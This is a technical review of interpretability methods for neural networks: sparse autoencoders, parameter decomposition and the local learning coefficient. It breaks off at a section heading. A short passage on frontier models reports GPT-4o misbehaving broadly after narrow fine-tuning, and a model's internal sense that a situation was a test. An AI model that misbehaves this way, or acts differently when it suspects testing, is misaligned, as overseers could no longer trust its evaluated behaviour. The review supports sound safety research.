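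If a language model's MLP neurons mostly represent one feature each, a dictionary method's success on the reconstruction model is weak evidence that it will improve on those neurons. The reconstruction model contains overlapping features by design, so methods do well on it by separating them. In a language model, the same method could split a neuron that represents only one feature. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing new dictionary methods with the neurons themselves, and testing on the small model cannot replace that comparison.

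Neurons are already a reasonable baseline for practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text and to steer open models. Detection with neurons was better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

If later tests show that many neurons each have several unrelated functions, removing one neuron could disrupt several features at once, as it does in the small model. Researchers would then need to separate those features before tracing a circuit. A dictionary's ability to recover known features from overlapping directions would also matter for MLP layers.

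## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these directions match the features the network uses. Training needs no labels, so the method can find features nobody thought to look for. Researchers first tested it on planted features in 2022, and by mid-2024 they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

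### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of non-negative numbers, one for each dictionary entry. Many papers call the entries features, but "latents" is clearer, because an entry may not match anything the model uses. Latent i has the activation

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i),

where e_i and b_i are learned. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

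x̂ = c + Σ f_i d_i,

where d_i is the latent's direction and c is a learned constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction loss, so a sparse autoencoder is a regression model whose target is its own input. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. This penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

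The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that stay on. If λ = 1 and a latent with a direction of length 1 should reproduce the value 2, the loss (2 − f)² + f is lowest when its activation f is 1.5. Bal measured this shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and re-optimising their activations, which rose by 22.5% on average. TopK autoencoders avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

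Even with a perfect dictionary, the penalty can favour the wrong feature. In the pentagon from the reconstruction model, the directions of features 1 and 3 sum to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The penalty is 2λ for using the two correct latents but only 0.618λ for using the wrong one, which reconstructs the activation equally well.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Attribution graphs use a version of this design.

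### Recovering planted features

In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses the feature directions, mixes a few of them at random for each sample, and gives the autoencoder only the mixtures. A simple recovery score finds the most similar latent for each of the G true directions and averages the similarities:

recovery = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(true direction g, d_j).

Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun used this score in Conjecture's 2022 interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built test data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They were slightly surprised that a plain sparse autoencoder recovered almost all the directions. It worked for penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten, and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

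In the experiments, when the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but missed the true directions. The team therefore looked for ways to identify good settings without ground truth. For example, two dictionaries that have both found the true features should agree.

On a language model with 31 million parameters, these signs were unclear. Dictionaries of different sizes had an average similarity of at most about 0.4. One of the researchers later suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. The synthetic data had also been easy, with only twice as many features as dimensions and features that were active independently of one another.

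### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They could not find a satisfactory single measure of success, so they combined several: whether the latents made sense to a reader, how often the latents fired, the reconstruction loss, and tests on toy models. They describe the toy-model tests as crucial to their early progress.

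One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, so this effect was independent evidence that the latent mattered to the model's computation. An autoencoder for a second model, which had a different random initialization, contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first latent. But Bricken and colleagues had picked this example partly because it was easy to test.

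Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
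| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 the same year. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

Templeton and colleagues had no planted directions to compare against, so they used the training loss as a rough guide to the dictionary's quality. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a latent's description fitted the text that activated it, and changed some latents to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge passed these tests and also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Such results are good evidence that particular latents are meaningful, but they provide little information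 about how much the dictionary missed. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured the model's computations.

### Features that form hierarchies

As dictionaries grow, a latent for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones, a pattern called feature splitting. For example, latents for dogs, birds and fish might replace a latent for animals.

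Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a direction g, at right angles and both of length 1. Text about a dog produces a + g, while text about other animals produces a. The autoencoder can reconstruct both perfectly in two ways:

- With latents along a and g, text about a dog activates both, at a cost of 2λ.
- With latents along a and a + g, text about a dog activates only the second, at a cost of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ.

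The second solution has a lower loss, but its "animal" latent does not fire when the animal is a dog. Similarly, the Arabic latent did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", on which another Arabic latent fired instead. Bal reports that David Chanin and colleagues later found absorption in autoencoders trained on large language models, and that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not remove it.

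The 2022 test could not have revealed absorption, because none of its planted features implied another. A slightly different toy model would have shown a related failure. The 2024 post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that the autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the features themselves, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. The penalty may again be the reason, because when every input has a colour and a shape, one latent for "red square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "red" and "square". The problem largely remained even when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature.

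### The wrong number of active latents

The researcher also has to decide how many latents may be active at once, either directly or through the penalty. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. Bal showed how much this choice matters by training TopK autoencoders on the reconstruction model that kept 22 of 32 features in eight dimensions. On average, about one of the 22 was active at a time. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

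| Latents active per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. Nine well-placed latents can reconstruct any vector in eight dimensions, so an autoencoder that may use nine or more can reach low error without finding the true directions. The effect is less extreme in a language model, where a few hundred active latents cannot span thousands of dimensions. But the result confirms what the 2022 experiments suggested, that a researcher who picks the setting with the lowest reconstruction error may get the worst dictionary.

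### Good scores on random networks

For a common interpretability score, one language model describes a latent from text that activates it, and another uses the description to predict where else the latent will fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers.

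One likely reason is that text is already structured. Even a random network gives each word its own embedding, so a latent can respond to "bridge" without the network having learned anything about bridges. A high score therefore shows that a latent fires in a recognisable pattern, but the pattern may come from the text. The causal test on the Arabic latent was stronger evidence of learned structure, because removing the latent affected what the model had learned to predict.

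In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts restricted to random or nearly random values. In the best-performing variant, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This variant scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary training, and matched or beat ordinary training at editing facts.

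The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the "nearly random" latents could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Fully random directions did clearly worse in two of the tests, lowering explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and scores for editing facts from about 0.73 to about 0.6. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The most worrying result was that a random encoder lowered the accuracy of probes that read a single latent only from 0.70 to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. A dictionary with 73,728 latents will contain some that correlate with almost any concept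 by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Comparisons with simple methods

If a dictionary has isolated a model's features, its latents should make good probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a collection of 113 probing datasets. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), probes built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations when data were scarce, when labels were noisy and when the test data differed from the training data. The datasets are now part of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

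Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts, while probes on sparse autoencoder latents generalised less well. The team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

AxBench, a benchmark published the same year, compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the steering test, the model had to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it.

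These comparisons favour methods that are trained to detect a specified concept. Logistic regression is trained on labelled examples, whereas a dictionary is trained without labels, which are used only to select its latents. The results are strong evidence against using a dictionary when labels are available, but the comparisons do not test whether a dictionary can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. Google DeepMind kept working on dictionaries and released a second collection, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025.

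In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reproduced the gap with planted features. They scored each latent as a detector of its closest true feature using F1, which combines the share of the latent's activations that coincide with the feature and the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88, while logistic regression with labels averaged 0.974. Allowing more active latents increased the share of appearances detected but also caused more false alarms, as it does in language models.

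They argue that the autoencoders are at fault, because every planted feature was a straight direction, as the method assumes. This is a convincing explanation of the synthetic results. But an autoencoder that solved the synthetic task might still fail on a language model, where some features may not be straight directions.

### Harder synthetic tests

SynthSAEBench also included the feature hierarchies and correlations that were missing in 2022. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. The autoencoders had only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

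Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent but packed them much more tightly. They ran one test in which all features were equally common and another in which some were thousands of times rarer than others. The table below compares these tests with the one from 2022, with interference estimated as √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions.

| Test | Features | Dimensions | Active at once | Interference | Result |
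|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | Almost all recovered |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally common | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK recovered 99.9%, three other designs almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK recovered 43%, the others 7–9% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | Best F1 about 0.88 |

TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so interference alone did not make the directions impossible to find. When frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost only the most common features. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so learning them barely reduces it. This is a serious weakness for safety work, where the behaviour of interest may be rare.

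The best design differs between tests. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, nested parts of the dictionary are each trained to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages the first latents to represent general concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents in SynthSAEBench but were among the three designs that failed in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. A ranking on synthetic data may therefore apply only to models with similar features. SynthSAEBench seems to resemble language models more closely, because Matryoshka autoencoders also do well on SAEBench despite their poor reconstructions.

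Researchers can also use planted features to check benchmarks. Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench. For one of them, a researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, then removes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. On a synthetic version of this task, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on this measure and one other fell during training at some settings, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one.

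The probing test with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure, but even it distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders. In the synthetic tests, a related measure had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, even though the dictionaries' similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small reported improvements on language models may therefore be noise. Chanin also cites a study in which only about 30% of latents reappeared when researchers retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start.

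### Matching directions that never fire

Most recovery scores compare only the decoder's directions with the true ones. But the encoder determines when a latent fires, so a latent can have the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. In July 2026, Bal checked for this problem in autoencoders trained on the small reconstruction model. For each of the 22 represented features, he took the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature alone 500 times, and recorded whether the latent fired and whether removing it changed the model's output.

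Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features had no causal effect in a poor autoencoder, overstates the result. The closest latent never fired for 17 of 22 features, but Bal identifies only one of those 17 as similar enough to count as recovered. In a repeat run, which gives a better comparison, the poor autoencoder recovered 18 features, three of which had latents that never fired. The good autoencoder recovered all 22, and two of these had latents that never fired despite similarities above 0.999.

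The cause was the simplest form of superposition, in which two features are stored in opposite directions. Bal's score ignored the sign of the similarity, so a single latent counted as a near-perfect match for both features, even though it fired for only one of them because its activation cannot be negative.

This is mostly a flaw in the score. Leaving both silent features out of the reconstruction would have added about 0.03 to the error, three times the total error Bal reported for autoencoders of this kind. Other latents must therefore have represented them, and a score that kept the sign could have identified those latents instead. SynthSAEBench also ignores the sign when it compares directions, but its F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times.

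The latents that never fired could still steer the model. When Bal set them to negative values, the output for the missing feature rose, with little effect on other features. A successful steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that the same latent works as a monitor.

Bal also tried the audit on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, using eight positive and eight negative prompts to estimate a direction for each of 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to their estimated direction. One of these latents never fired, but seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the directions estimated from so few prompts may have been poor. Checking whether a latent fires requires only one pass through the encoder, and the synthetic tests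 could have included this check from the start.

### Dictionaries on frontier models

AI companies have continued to use dictionaries to investigate particular behaviours. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why GPT-4o began to misbehave broadly after they trained it on bad advice in one narrow area. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a latent associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this latent made the misbehaviour more common, and weakening it made the misbehaviour less common. The same year, Anthropic used latents in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study how the model represented the suspicion that a situation was a test.

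When researchers use a dictionary to choose what to investigate and then test their hypotheses with interventions, the dictionary can be useful even if it is incomplete. It is much less suited to showing that a model has no dangerous features, because such a feature may be too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, or a narrower latent may have absorbed it.

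## Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simple parts, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders split up the activations that those weights produce. The parts are chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for each input, and removing any combination of the others doesn't change the output. Parts with these properties would be good candidates for the mechanisms that the network learned.

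Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey worked on all three versions of parameter decomposition. They tested the attribution-based version (January 2025) and the stochastic version (June 2025) on small regression models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. They and their colleagues used the adversarial version (May 2026) to decompose a small language model.

### The training objective

In the latest version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

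W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each part u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It maps an input x to (v_c·x)u_c, so its output depends only on the component of x along v_c and is always a multiple of u_c. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that operate on features in superposition.

A second network, the importance function, takes in the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. To test these values, the researchers multiply each part by

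m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 has strength r, so the test can remove it fully, partly or not at all. Δ always has importance 0. Training then minimises five terms:

- The size of Δ, so that the parts add up to the original weights.
- The sum of g^p over all parts, which pushes importances towards 0.
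- The change in the model's output when r is random.
- The change in the output when an optimiser picks r to do as much damage as possible.
- A penalty on parts that are important often, which favours simpler parts.

Parameter decomposition measures the change in output with squared error for regression models and with KL divergence for language models. KL divergence is 0 when two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

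The last term favors splitting a part that does unrelated jobs. Even a rank-one part can do two, for example one when v·x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Suppose such a part is important at 1,000 tokens, 500 for each job. Splitting it in two leaves the sum of importances at 1,000, so the second term does not favor splitting it. The last term adds a penalty of s log₂(1 + s) for each part that is important at s tokens. This penalty is 9,967 for the combined part and 8,969 in total for the two separate ones, so splitting lowers the loss.

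### Removing parts in any combination

Take a model that outputs 3x, and write its weight as 3 + 5 − 5.

| Parts kept | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|
| 3, 5 and −5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 |
| 3 and −5 | −2 |

Removing the parts with weights 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant in a test that only removed them together. Removing either one alone changes the output a great deal, so both count as important under the stricter test, which also removes them separately. The decomposition then needs three important parts when one is enough, and training therefore favours a single part with weight 3.

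The weaker test would also accept parts that have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input unchanged. Two parts, one for each coordinate, are enough, but most inputs need both. For three inputs of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, we could instead use three parts, each projecting onto the direction of one input. Each input then needs only its own part. The three parts add up to 1.5 times the original matrix, so we add a remainder of −0.5 times the matrix to correct the sum. The output for each of these inputs is correct if we keep everything or keep only the input's own part. But if we remove only the remainder, the output is 1.5 times the correct size.

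With more inputs, the same trick produces more parts, until the decomposition is a lookup table of the training data. This is an extreme form of the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. The stricter test rules out such decompositions and also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

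### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the method, in which each part is a complete set of weights for the whole network. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to an output, runs the network with only the k parts with the highest estimates, and trains those parts to reproduce the output. A penalty keeps the rank of each part low.

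The method was tested on three models. The first was the reconstruction model that stores five features in two dimensions. The second had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 input numbers using only 50 neurons. The third did the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. In all three, the method found parts that matched the individual features or functions with a small error.

The method would have been very hard to scale up. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 parts for the language model of 2026 would have meant storing about 280 billion numbers. The researcher also had to choose k, the number of parts in use, and the method found the right parts only for a narrow range of settings. It used gradients to estimate causal importance, which they often do poorly. The parts it recovered in the reconstruction model were also about 10% too small.

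### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size parts with rank-one parts, and gradients and the choice of k with learned importances and random removal. On the five-feature reconstruction model, the method started with 20 parts and used five. The directions of those five had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true directions, and their lengths were 99.3% of the correct value. A model with 40 features in ten dimensions gave similar results.

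Another test used the five-feature model with an extra matrix in its hidden layer that copied its two-dimensional input. The correct decomposition has seven parts, five for the features and two for the copying step. Stochastic decomposition found all seven, while the attribution-based version failed. The stochastic method also handled a version of the ReLU task with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, although results on the multi-layer models varied with the random seed.

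The two methods gave different results for the 50-neuron model. Both found 100 parts in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one for each function. For the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs, Braun and colleagues had also reported about 100 parts, but stochastic decomposition found one 50-dimensional mechanism that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. They are probably right, because the new decomposition matches the model's weights more closely. But they also say they were originally unsure what the true mechanism was. Since the new result helped settle that question, it cannot also be tested against the answer, so the small model provided less validation for this matrix than its size suggests.

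The penalty on importance also needed tuning. When it was too weak, several parts shared one function, and when it was too strong, the 50-dimensional mechanism broke into about 100 pieces. On a small model, researchers can check which setting gives the expected answer, but on a language model they don't know what answer to expect.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to transformers. In a small model trained to copy repeated patterns, the method recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 small, removing one or two rank-one parts lowered the probability of a chosen fact, such as "golf" for Tiger Woods, and left unrelated facts largely intact. This is encouraging evidence about particular parts, but it does not test whether the whole decomposition is correct. The study notes that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

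### What random removal missed

Randomly removing supposedly unimportant parts was enough for many small models. When researchers applied this method to language models, they found decompositions in which removing a well-chosen set of those parts made the output worse than guessing.

The gap between the errors from random and adversarial removal grows with the number of parts. Suppose 1,000 unimportant parts contribute to an output, half adding 0.01 and half adding −0.01, so that they cancel. If each part is multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel too, and the typical error is 0.01 × √(1,000/12), or 0.09. An adversary that removes only the negative parts causes an error of 5. For N parts, the ratio between the two errors is √(3N), which is about 8 for the 20 parts in the five-feature test and about 340 for the 38,912 parts that Bushnaq and colleagues later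 gave their language model. Validating only on the small model would therefore have made random removal look much safer than it is.

The same example shows how an adversarial test can be too strict. A network that computes in superposition has many inactive circuits that each add a little interference, and an adversary can choose removals that make the interference add up. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call those circuits unimportant, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for every input in a batch. It then has to exploit flaws that are consistent across inputs, because it can't tailor the removals to the interference on each one.

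The new version also computes each part's importance with a transformer that takes in activations from every layer, whereas the stochastic version used only that part's own activation. It also prevents the strengths from going below zero during training, which largely eliminated the splitting that had appeared when the penalty on importance was too strong.

### Decomposing a language model

The language model has four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and 205 were important at a typical token.

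The table shows how well the model predicts text when the researchers keep different parts and leave out Δ. The last column gives the point in the original training run when the model had the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the rest at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

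The last row is the fairest comparison with the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which preserved about a tenth of the training compute, because it gives the result after removing everything the method considers unimportant. The autoencoder replaced one layer's activations, while this decomposition replaces nearly the whole model. But GPT-4 is far larger, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

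Choosing adversarially which "unimportant" parts to remove did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the model matched the original less well than uniform guessing would. The researchers think that much better robustness is possible. They are unsure how much is necessary, but suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals that someone might realistically want to make.

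### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with the important parts of their decomposition or with transcoders. With the same number of active elements, the decomposition raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting elements. However, they had trained the transcoders to imitate each layer and the decomposition to preserve the final output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the decomposition no longer had a clear advantage. Those transcoders did well mainly in the setting they were trained for, while the decomposition also worked in others.

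The parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents on a test in which a language model tried to pick out the one passage that did not activate a part from several that did. The parts scored competitively only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it barely changes the loss.

The clearest difference was in feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). The number of active transcoder latents, however, grew roughly in line with dictionary size. This is good evidence that the number of parts in use reflects something about the model, while the number of active latents largely reflects the dictionary size the researcher chose. It does not show that the parts are the right ones.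 The comparison also left out individual neurons, the baseline Arora and colleagues recommend for new dictionary methods.

### Attention across several heads

Circuit analysis usually treats each attention head as a unit, but a computation can involve several heads. Rank-one parts of the query and key matrices can span all the heads in a layer. The attention score between a token with activations x and an earlier one with activations x′ is then a sum over pairs of parts, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

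score = Σ (v_q·x)(u_q·R u_k)(v_k·x′).

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The middle factor differs between heads, so a single pair can affect each head differently. The model's second layer used 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which gives 720 pairs.

One pair was active at nearly every token and directed attention to recent tokens. One head in this layer looks like a standard "previous token" head, with about 60% of its attention on the token before. But removing that pair's query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part made little difference. Patching heads one at a time could easily have failed to reveal that they share this mechanism.

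Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key parts that respond to "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "there is", mainly in two attention heads. The detector is crude, since it also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Small circuits that fail the stricter test

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would still predict "her" with everything else removed, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, the six parts gave "her" a probability of 90%, higher than the full model's, and they also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

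The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they do not include what the model uses to suppress other answers. When an adversary could restore any of the other parts, the answer's probability fell below 0.05%. A search that included adversarial removal kept 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 44%.

A second example shows how the easier test can mislead. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 55%. Removing the relevant attention outputs in its second layer cut this to 1.5%. But when the researchers removed the same outputs from a circuit of 158 parts, with everything else switched off, the probability stayed near 100%. From that test alone, they would have concluded that the layer did not matter. They expect the same problem in much of the earlier research that finds circuits by masking components.

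Even the larger circuits are incomplete explanations. They use gradients to show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but they don't show the function that connects the two parts.

### Editing emoticons

If a part carries out one small computation, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on most other colons. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

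They compared this with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The manual edit needed no training examples of its own, though finding the part had required decomposing the whole model. They also acknowledge that they chose this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons. So although the experiment is good evidence about this one part, it is weak evidence that editing would work as well elsewhere.

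### Cost and distance from frontier models

The computing resources needed for decomposition are a serious obstacle for a model with a trillion parameters, which is about 15,000 times larger than this one. The rank-one parts are manageable in size, with about 120 million numbers for the 28 million weights they describe. But the importance function's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps explain.

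Training the language model used 52 billion tokens, and decomposing it used 13 billion. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. The random and adversarial runs add to this. The ratio may differ for larger models, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only a chosen subset of its data to save computation. They also expect to need better adversaries and importance functions.

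Some of the remaining problems are conceptual. A mechanism that spans several matrices appears as several rank-one parts, which have to be grouped afterwards, and the current grouping method does not detect mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens. There is also no general measure of how simple a part is. Researchers use rank and frequency of use as proxies, and they added the frequency penalty only because rank had proved inadequate.

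## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is a single number that roughly measures how many directions in a network's parameter space the data constrain near a trained solution. Researchers hope that tracking it during training will show when a model learns something new, even if they don't know in advance what to look for. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same outputs.

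### Volume and three small cases

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a whole number. When m = 1, as in the cases below, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying the weights precisely enough to halve the error therefore takes λ more bits.

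- **All directions constrained.** If the loss is a₁w₁² + … + a_d w_d² with every a positive, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(ε/a_i). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Ordinary linear regression with d weights and enough varied data works this way.
- **Two parameters that can cancel.** If the loss is (u + v)², the low-loss region is a strip. Its width shrinks in proportion to √ε but its length stays the same, so λ = 1/2. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing.
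- **A flatter direction.** If the loss is u⁴, it stays below ε while u lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The steepness values a_i affect c but not λ. In the last case the second derivative at zero, which measures curvature, is 0, the same as for a parameter that the model doesn't use. The coefficient still differs between the two, because an unused parameter adds nothing to it.

The coefficient also affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. With n training examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of n × loss + λ log n, ignoring smaller terms. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The learner prefers the simpler, lower-coefficient solution until n reaches about 9,100, then switches abruptly to the other. Applying this to ordinary training is an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

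### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead move the weights at random near the trained solution w* and measure how much the loss rises:

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

Here β is usually 1/log n, and each draw w has a probability proportional to

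exp(−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the draws close to w*. If the loss along one direction is ½μu², the draws have variance 1/(nβμ + γ), so the direction adds

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ when nβμ is much larger than γ, and zero when the direction is flat. A u⁴ direction adds ¼ if γ is small enough. The estimator therefore gives the right answer in the three cases above, provided that the settings let every constrained direction count in full.

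Researchers produce the draws with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It resembles ordinary training on small batches, but every step also adds random noise and a pull back towards w*.

### The check on deep linear networks

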